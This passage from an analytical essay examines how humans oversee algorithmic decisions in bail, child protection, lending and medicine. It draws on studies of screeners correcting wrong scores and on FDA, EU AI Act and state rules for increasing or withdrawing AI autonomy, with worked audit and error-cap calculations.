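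Later work is more careful about what the data can prove. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading if they ignore what judges know privately. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can still give only a range of answers when the judge sees more than the algorithm does. To give a single figure, it must assume that the records account for whom judges release and that everyone had some chance of either decision.

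### Judges see only one kind of mistake

Selective labels also affect the person overseeing the AI. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone they released went on to commit a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have come back for trial. A judge who learns from experience, or who worries about re-election, has a reason to detain too many people.

Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 50 percent. One explanation that fits the results is that the recommendation let judges share the blame if a released defendant was arrested again. If so, they were responding to this as well as to information about the defendant. This may have been good for the defendants, but a judge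 who follows a recommendation in order to share the blame isn't checking it.

### Overriding the Allegheny score

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected maltreatment a year and cannot investigate them all. Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have received a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. State law requires an investigation of abuse reports. The screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect.

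Allegheny County describes its score in two ways. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The second description is more exact. The difference matters because removal is a decision by the same system that uses the score, and it normally follows an investigation. A low score for a neglected child whom nobody visits may therefore count as correct.

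For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. This gave researchers a rare chance to see what screeners do with wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

After the tool was introduced, the share of the model's highest-risk reports that screeners investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. But they did not rely on the score alone. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of reports whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been understated, compared with 15 percent of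 the others in that range.

Screeners were less good at resisting false alarms. The tool labels reports with the highest scores "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all reports with this label and 57 percent of those given it by mistake. Some of the families in the mislabeled reports may have needed a visit anyway.

These screeners could look up the records behind the score, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, and they wonder whether newer staff would do as well. The errors were also relatively easy to detect, because a screener with the correct records could notice that the tool had missed a family's history. An error in what the model had learned would not create such a mismatch with the records. The study shows that people can catch a miscalculated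 score, but it cannot show how often they corrected a properly calculated score that was wrong about a child.

It is unclear whether the tool alone would have been more accurate than the screeners. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated an earlier analysis after the county sent them corrected data. In the earlier analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool alone and 50.4 percent for workers using it. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can settle the question.

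The result on race was more robust. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a much smaller gap.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk reports, where investigation became the default. The two findings are compatible because screeners with the tool treated Black and white families more alike than screeners did before it, and more alike than the tool would have alone. Two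 of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also mention that screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had assessed, whether or not anyone investigated. The screeners had access to hundreds of facts about each family but no way to find out which ones mattered.

### An outcome that the agency does not control

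The best evidence comes from a county in Colorado that uses a similar score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 children to have the score available or hidden when a team of social workers discussed their case. They followed the children through statewide hospital records. A hospital treats a broken arm whether or not a social worker has visited, so the records included the 70 percent of children who were not investigated as well as those who were.

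When teams could see the score, children had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families. A combined index of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average effect that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Investigators found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent, which suggests that the teams were better at choosing which families to investigate.

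The workers' better choices did not come from following the score, since children with high scores were no more likely than before to get a visit. The score summarised the family's history but left out the current allegation, which the workers heard in full. Grimon and Mills think the summary let the teams concentrate on what had changed in the family, and notes from the discussions give some support to this.

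The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial's results because it relies on assumptions about visits that never took place. Hospital records are also an imperfect measure, because some neglect never leads to a hospital visit. Still, the trial's design avoids the worst of the selective labels problem, and other agencies could copy it.

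### Lending to people who would normally be refused

Lenders have dealt with selective labels for decades, traditionally through reject inference. Analysts build a model from approved applicants, use it to guess which refused applicants would have defaulted, add the guesses to the data and rebuild the model. The guesses add no new facts about the refused applicants. Suppose approved applicants with a certain credit score default 10 percent of the time, but the lender refused others with the same score because they had just lost their jobs. If the job loss isn't in the data, the method will assign them a 10 percent risk too. In 1993, the statisticians David Hand and William Henley argued that reject inference cannot be relied on without further information or assumptions.

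Lenders can get that information by checking whether refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender, but that lender chose its borrowers too. Approving a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse is more reliable.

Say a lender has 10,000 applicants, approves 7,000 and sees 350 of them default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3.5 to 33.5 percent. Now suppose it also lends $1,000 each to 300 of the 3,000 likely refusals, chosen at random, and 90 default. The default rate among all 3,000 is then probably between 25 and 35 percent, which puts the rate for all applicants between about 11 and 14 percent. If each default costs $600 and each repaid loan earns $100, the experiment costs

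90 × $600 − 210 × $100 = $33,000.

For this price, the lender learns how often its AI wrongly refuses people, and may find that some groups of refused applicants are good customers. It still can't see how applicants who turn down its terms would have repaid, and they may differ from those who accept.

This helps explain why lenders can reasonably let software decide on small loans by itself. They can measure both kinds of mistake within a year or two and cap the loss on each one. Default also hurts the borrower, so the loans should be small and the terms no worse than usual.

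### Why courts cannot easily copy the lenders

The same experiment would be just as informative in a bail court. If judges released a random 60 of the 300 detained defendants and 24 of them failed, the failure rate under full release would probably be between 22 and 30 percent. Without the experiment, it could be anywhere from 14 to 44 percent. Nobody would need to be jailed at random, because the outcomes of released defendants are already known.

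But a lender risks mostly its own money, and its customers choose to borrow. If a court releases a man it considers violent, the people he might hurt have not agreed to take part, and the court cannot cap the damage the way a lender can limit the size of a loan. The objection is even stronger in child protection, where the experiment would leave some children in homes that a court thinks dangerous. The children cannot consent, and a death cannot be reversed. People also have a claim to a decision based on the facts of their case, which a judge does not give them by using a lottery to jail one defendant and free an identical one.

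This last objection is weaker than it seems, because defendants are already assigned to judges by chance. In the example above, 150 of every 1,000 defendants are jailed or released depending on which judge they get. Although nobody designed this as an experiment, researchers can learn from it without causing further harm.

Agencies can also randomise the information instead of the decision, as in Colorado. In Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score. The score made little difference overall, but only one judge took part. A bolder court could randomise release when several judges disagree about a defendant, since either decision is then defensible. It would learn nothing about defendants whom every judge would detain, but an AI's independent judgement would also be hardest to accept in those cases.

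### Whether the law asks people for something they cannot do

American courts that use risk scores leave the bail decision to a judge. In Allegheny County, which still describes its child protection tool as in use, the score supports the staff's judgement and does not replace it. Illinois dropped a similar tool, as Ho and Burke (2022) report in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, and Oregon dropped one in 2022.

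European law goes further in lending. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act requires human oversight of most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025, it has also banned using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but it allows software that supports a human's assessment of the facts. In the United States, lenders may automate the decision but must be able to give refused applicants specific reasons.

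*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that little evidence supports these policies, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that they do harm by making doubtful algorithms look safe and shifting blame to the staff who use them.

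One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no use if it cannot change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

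His evidence on bail is less conclusive than he suggests. Judges often override recommendations to release, and several studies found that they are harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. That disparity is a good reason to distrust the overrides, but a higher detention rate alone doesn't prove they were mistaken, since nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. He also wrote before the Colorado trial, and he acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners corrected many errors.

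He does not want the algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it, and that the public then approve its use. The Colorado county could now provide that evidence, but most courts could not.

Defenders of human review can answer that it has purposes besides accuracy. Green himself cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who argues that automated decisions threaten due process when people get no notice of them and no real chance to challenge them. He also cites Reuben Binns, who argues that justice for an individual requires human judgement. On this view, a defendant is entitled to explain a missed court date to a person who listens, even if the explanation doesn't improve the judge's predictions.

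This is a good reason to keep a judge in decisions about liberty and family, but it supports a hearing more than a routine check by staff. Reporting published by the Pulitzer Center found that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers were not allowed to know the families' scores. A screener who overrides a bad score may spare a family an investigation, but if the screener accepts the score, the family cannot challenge it because they have not seen it.

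## Oversight regimes compared across kinds of medical decision

Some medical decisions are much easier to check than others. The table applies the three positions on oversight to eight medical decisions. Under the first position, a clinician approves every consequential decision. Under the second, a regulator licenses the system instead. Under the third, the system gets more autonomy on tasks that people can check well. The entries for the positions are interpretations, since few of their supporters have discussed all eight decisions.

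| Decision | Outcome delay | Verification cost | Can anyone estimate the counterfactual? | Reversible? | Clinician approves | License the system | Follow checkability | Now allowed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing | Hours; years for complications | Low | Yes, from other days and trials | Partly: sugar treats low glucose, but nobody can remove the insulin | Clinician prescribes the system and sets its limits | AI acts alone | AI acts alone | AI acts alone in authorised devices |
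| Eye screening | None for visible damage; years for sight loss | Low | Not needed for the reading | Until the patient loses sight | Specialist confirms each result | AI acts alone | AI acts alone, with random rereading | AI acts alone in authorised devices |
| Prescription renewal | Days to years | Low with the full record | Rarely needed | Usually, if someone notices in time | Physician signs each one | AI acts alone after a supervised pilot | AI acts alone only if it has the full record | Pilot in Utah, starting with physician approval |
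| Record summaries | None | High | Not needed | Until someone acts on the summary | Clinician checks each one before using it | Free use after tests for omissions | Draft only, with full-chart audits | Largely outside device rules |
| Mammogram reading | About two years for interval cancers | Modest | For groups, by trial | A recall is; a missed cancer may not be | Radiologist reads every image | AI clears low-risk images after a trial | Radiologist reads every image until a trial reports interval cancers | AI assists; a physician must interpret every image |
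| Sepsis alerts | Hours to days | Moderate: experts disagree about onset | For groups, by hiding alerts at random | A false alarm usually is; a missed case often is not | AI alerts, staff treat | AI alerts after a trial, staff treat | AI alerts, staff treat | AI advises; urgent alerts count as devices |
| Treatment choice | Days to decades | High | For groups, by trial; poorly from old records | Varies | Doctor decides | AI acts alone on guideline-based choices | AI acts alone only where a proven early measure exists | AI mostly advises; some tools fall outside device rules |
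| Withdrawal of life support | Usually days | Low for the death; no check reveals lost recoveries | Barely, from places that continue treatment | No | Doctor and family decide | Doctor and family decide | Doctor and family decide | Doctor and family decide; AI may inform them |

### Where the positions agree

Doctors can't realistically approve an insulin adjustment every five minutes. Supporters of clinician approval can treat the pump's prescription, including its targets and limits, as the approval. The three positions then lead to the same arrangement.

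They also agree that software should send sepsis alerts and that staff should decide on treatment, but they differ on the evidence a hospital needs before using the alerts. A licensing board could demand a randomised trial of the alert, while a hospital that relies on its doctors to ignore bad alerts has little reason to run one.

All three positions hold that a person should make the final decision about life support, but for different reasons: the family needs someone who can answer for the decision, no licensing board could measure how often an AI was right, and no later check would reveal which patients might have recovered. All three would still allow an AI's forecast of death, treating it only as advice, even though such a forecast can be self-fulfilling. Hospitals therefore need rules about when doctors may see the forecast, as well as about who decides.

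### Where they split

The clearest conflict is over eye screening. The software is useful because it improves access, and waiting for a specialist to confirm each result would undo that gain. The case for letting the software act alone is strong because rereading a random sample of images exposes errors quickly.

Each position leads to a different answer on prescription renewals. Only the position based on checkability requires the test results and notes that Utah's AI may lack, and it would exclude some patients who have no regular doctor.

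The oversight regimes that are usually stricter are more lenient with record summaries. A rule about "consequential decisions" may not cover summaries at all, and licensing schemes tend to give low-risk functions more freedom. Only the position based on checkability treats them as a serious problem. That seems right, because several doctors may rely on one faulty summary without knowing what it left out. Reading every chart in full would defeat the purpose of summarizing, so the practical safeguard is to audit a random sample.

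A licensing board that accepted detection rates as proof might let AI clear low-risk mammograms now. A board that required data on interval cancers would have to wait for a large trial, and until then its rule would be the same as the one based on checkability.

### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, federal oversight depends on whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises clinicians is not a device. Congress created this exemption in 2016 and set four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from the body. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as notes, test results and guidelines. It must support a clinician's judgement, not replace it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician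 does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA classes programs that read mammograms or eye photographs as medical devices. It does the same for programs that interpret continuous glucose readings, because it regards those readings as a pattern, but it treats a single glucose result as ordinary information. Software can fall outside the device rules if it helps a clinician assemble discharge papers, but not if it makes recommendations directly to patients.

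The independent-review condition comes closest among these rules to testing whether a recommendation can be checked. The FDA believes that clinicians making urgent decisions probably lack time to examine the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when they are rushed. It therefore counts software for time-critical decisions as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency has not defined "time-critical".

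The FDA considers how long the clinician has to decide, not how long it takes to find out whether the decision was right. If software predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, the FDA oversees it as a device. If it uses the same ordinary measurements to predict the risk of future events in general, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The agency is similarly lenient towards software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant, provided that a clinician reviews the estimate. A hospital could discover a faulty 24-hour forecast within weeks, but a faulty one-year forecast, which gets less oversight, might go unnoticed for well over a year.

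The FDA can reply that a clinician with time to think can question a one-year forecast or ask a colleague. That helps if the software used the wrong blood pressure, but not much if it weighted the right measurements badly, since neither the clinician nor the colleague will soon learn how such patients fare. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data, validation studies and any missing inputs, and says that some may need to test usability. Its recommendations do not include measuring how many wrong answers clinicians catch.

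Device regulation does not address missing counterfactuals separately either. Software that ranks treatments can be exempt if it draws on well-accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines, and meets the other conditions. This is reasonable when the guideline is based on trials, but less so when it records only what experts usually do.

### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, for comment in August 2026. It changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the FDA paper's central idea as a grid. One axis ranks software by autonomy, from giving information to directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The other ranks the consequences of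 a wrong output from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high. Prescribing antibiotics without a doctor for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A developer could not lower the rating by adding a line telling patients to consult their doctor.

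The "competency" approach resembles the proposals to license AI like doctors. Developers would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on up to ten abilities, such as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and serving different groups of patients equally well. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would missing an emergency. Developers would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways:

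- running the device on past patients' data
- running it silently on live cases
- testing it with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which might be randomised.

Of these, only a randomised study reliably estimates the counterfactual, and the FDA does not expect to require a prospective study every time. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion that developers compare a device with an expert panel or with "a median clinician in practice". This standard is sensible for strep throat, which a laboratory test can confirm, but poor for forecasts after cardiac arrest, because a device could match the median doctor by making the same mistakes.

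The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of sampled cases and checks for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues that this approach would save developers money and give the agency more evidence.

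The exchange could work well for insulin advice, because monitoring would expose most errors quickly, but mammogram patients would bear the extra uncertainty for years. Repeated benchmark tests could still reveal overnight that a supplier has changed the underlying model, but they cannot show how many cancers the device is missing in current patients. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered to make this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant in practice.

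Neither axis of the grid takes account of how soon anyone would notice an error. Engineers have a simple way to include this. In failure mode and effects analysis, they score each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. Suppose a wrong insulin dose and a missed cancer both score 8 for severity and 2 for frequency, but 2 and 9 for difficulty of detection. The totals are

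8 × 2 × 2 = 32 and 8 × 2 × 9 = 144.

The FDA's grid would put the two systems in the same place if they acted with equal independence. The scores are crude, but adding a third axis for detection would at least require developers to explain how they expect to find their systems' errors.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid but asks for refinements. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care providers want device makers to be responsible for the safety of their devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes legal experts' doubts about the agency's authority over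 devices that can do a doctor's work.

Rules may take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued its main guidance years later. The agency has not yet explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

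Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The safeguards must suit the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Two people must confirm a result only for certain kinds of biometric identification. The article does not otherwise require anyone to approve each decision, so an insulin pump that acts alone can comply.

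Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In a survey they cite, only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready.

The timetable for enforcing the high-risk rules has changed from the August 2026 date that Dennstädt and colleagues give. The original Act set 2 August 2026 for uses that it lists individually, such as the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical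 devices into a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, so Article 14 may never apply to them in its present form.

Neither article deals with delayed results. Regulators could read "context" to include how soon errors appear, and technical standards could then specify what that requires. However, a system's logs must be kept for only six months unless another law requires longer. If a woman discovers a cancer 20 months after the AI rated her mammogram as low-risk, the hospital may still have the image but no record of how the system handled it.

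Reporting rules have a similar gap when the counterfactual can't be observed. Under EU device law, manufacturers must report a serious incident once they think it reasonably possible that their product caused it. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support because of software's wrong forecast, the death looks expected, and nobody has a reason to suspect the software.

### State sandboxes and model bills

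American states regulate the practice of medicine, and some have begun to waive their rules for AI. Utah's prescription pilot starts with approval by physicians and switches to review after the fact once the AI has handled a set number of patients. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without some of the licences normally required. Three years is long enough to evaluate prescription renewals that a pharmacist can check against the record, but too short to learn whether an AI that manages diabetes prevents blindness.

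*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, would turn such experiments into a permanent system. The American Legislative Exchange Council, an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has posted a member's draft with largely the same text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft becomes the council's official model policy only if the board approves it.

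Under the bill, whether an AI needs a licence depends on its role and the patient's condition. Fully autonomous AI always needs one. AI that only advises needs one for critical or time-sensitive conditions if people rely on it in place of their own judgement, but not for preventive care or chronic disease. Like the FDA's guidance, the bill treats urgency as the main danger and is most lenient about advice whose results take longest to appear.

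New licences would be provisional, normally for at least two years. During that time the state could limit the number of patients, restrict the service to certain places or conditions, or have physicians review a fixed number of cases. A company could apply to move from supervised to full autonomy by submitting data showing that its AI performs at least as well as people do. It would have to report its performance every year, and the state could suspend the licence if safety declined.

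This is close to a working procedure for raising and withdrawing autonomy, but several details favour raising it. A company can ask to leave the provisional stage early. The state would presume that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific safety risk supported by data, and such data are scarce when outcomes take a long time to appear. A general rule restricting what licensed AI may do would need six votes from a nine-member advisory board. States would also have to recognise many licences from other states, so a licence granted by a lenient state could be valid in stricter ones.

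Two years is also too short for cancer screening. If an AI cleared mammograms throughout a two-year provisional licence, only women screened at the start would have completed two years of follow-up by the time the licence ended. Companies would have to keep a copy of each version of their software for two years so that investigators could replay a decision, but a tumour may appear after that. The requirement also exempts parts that the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model, which may have caused the mistake.

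### How few trials test AI that acts alone

All these regimes need evidence about autonomous systems, but there is little. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) counted 8,532 AI studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov through April 2026. In 59 percent, researchers tested the AI on past data or ran it silently. Only 184, or 2.2 percent, involved a system that could adjust treatment without a person reviewing each decision.

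Of those 184 trials, 125 were about controlling blood glucose. Another ten controlled anaesthesia or sedation, and others adjusted oxygen, ventilation or drugs that raise blood pressure. Outside glucose control, such trials make up 0.7 percent of the total. One compares experienced anaesthetists with an AI that doses a sedative during surgical abortions without an anaesthetist's involvement. Nearly all these systems have a sensor that shows the effect within minutes or hours. Researchers have mostly tested autonomy where results are quick, which fits the position based on checkability but leaves the harder cases almost untested.

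These figures are approximate because language models classified most of the studies from their registry entries. The definition covers AI that adjusts treatment, so the figures may also leave out software that clears images or screens eyes by itself. The studies are small, with half enrolling 193 people or fewer. Even if an AI treated 193 patients without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.6 percent.

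### Moving a decision up or down the scale

A regime that adjusts autonomy needs to know what evidence justifies each step, and what would reverse it. One possible set of rules follows.

| Step | Evidence needed | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|
| From silent running to advice | Accurate answers on cases that clinicians had not yet acted on | Performance falls on a fixed set of test cases |
| From advice to action after approval | A comparison showing that patients do at least as well when clinicians see the advice, and a measured share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers miss too many planted errors |
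| From approval to later review | Enough verified cases, in each important group of patients, to put the error rate below an agreed limit | A random audit finds too many errors |
| From later review to acting alone | A trial using the outcome that matters, or a proven early measure, and a reliable way to detect serious errors | New outcome data are worse than the trial's, or the detection system fails |

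Many kinds of medical decision should move only partway toward AI autonomy. A sepsis alert can remain advice indefinitely, and a decision to withdraw life support cannot move past the first step.

An agency should set the trigger for suspension before anyone has patients or revenue to lose. Suppose the agreed limit is 1 error in 100 decisions and auditors check 300 random decisions a month. If the AI is exactly at the limit, they should expect to find about three errors. If the rule is to suspend the AI at eight or more, that AI has about a 1 percent chance of being suspended each month, or 13 percent over a year. If the true error rate has risen to 3 percent, the audit has a 68 percent chance of triggering suspension in the first month and about a 90 percent chance within two. During a suspension, clinicians should normally go back to approving decisions, so the hospital has to keep enough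 people who can still do that work.

This trigger works only if auditors can recognise errors when they look. Where they must wait for outcomes, the agency can limit the damage by capping the number of decisions whose results nobody yet knows. If the AI's error rate might be 3 percent instead of 1 percent, every 100 decisions bring two extra errors. An agency that will tolerate at most 50 extra errors before the results start to arrive should therefore allow no more than

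50 / 0.02 = 2,500

unresolved decisions at a time. If results arrive the next day, the AI can make 2,500 decisions a day. If they take two years, it can make about 100 a month. Decisions whose counterfactual stays hidden never leave the count, so the AI would reach the cap and stop unless a trial supplied an estimate for the group. The Cicero Institute's bill allows caps on patient numbers, but it also lets patients with severe or multiple chronic conditions bypass them with a physician's referral and their own consent. Those patients may have the most to gain, and also the most to lose from an error that nobody notices.

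Expiry dates should depend on the outcome too. A licence based on an early measure could last until the real outcome is due, then allow the AI less autonomy if the company has not produced the results. The FDA already approves some drugs on early measures and requires companies to confirm the benefit later. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 such approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for only 20. If an AI's licence continued automatically while the results were pending, patients could spend years relying on a system that does not help them.

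The FDA has asked how to divide responsibility for paying for follow-up among manufacturers, hospitals and others. Developers are the natural choice, because they profit from greater autonomy and know when their software has changed. But a start-up may close before a slow outcome appears, so it should set the money aside at the start. The Cicero Institute's bill requires a bond of at least $50,000, but the bond covers claims and operational failures, not research. The bill also requires a failing company to transfer its patients' data to a successor within 72 hours, which would at least make later follow-up possible.

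The developer should not choose the auditors, as Doctronic did when its own physicians reviewed its renewals in Utah. An agency could hire them instead, using a fee collected on each decision. If checking a renewal against the full record costs $20 and auditors check 5 percent of renewals, the fee would be $1, on top of the $4 that patients pay now. For an AI that clears mammograms, hospitals would also have to follow women for years and link their records to a cancer registry. Where doctors are scarce, public funds would probably have to cover much of the cost of oversight, because a fee large enough to cover it could make the service unaffordable for patients who have no other care.
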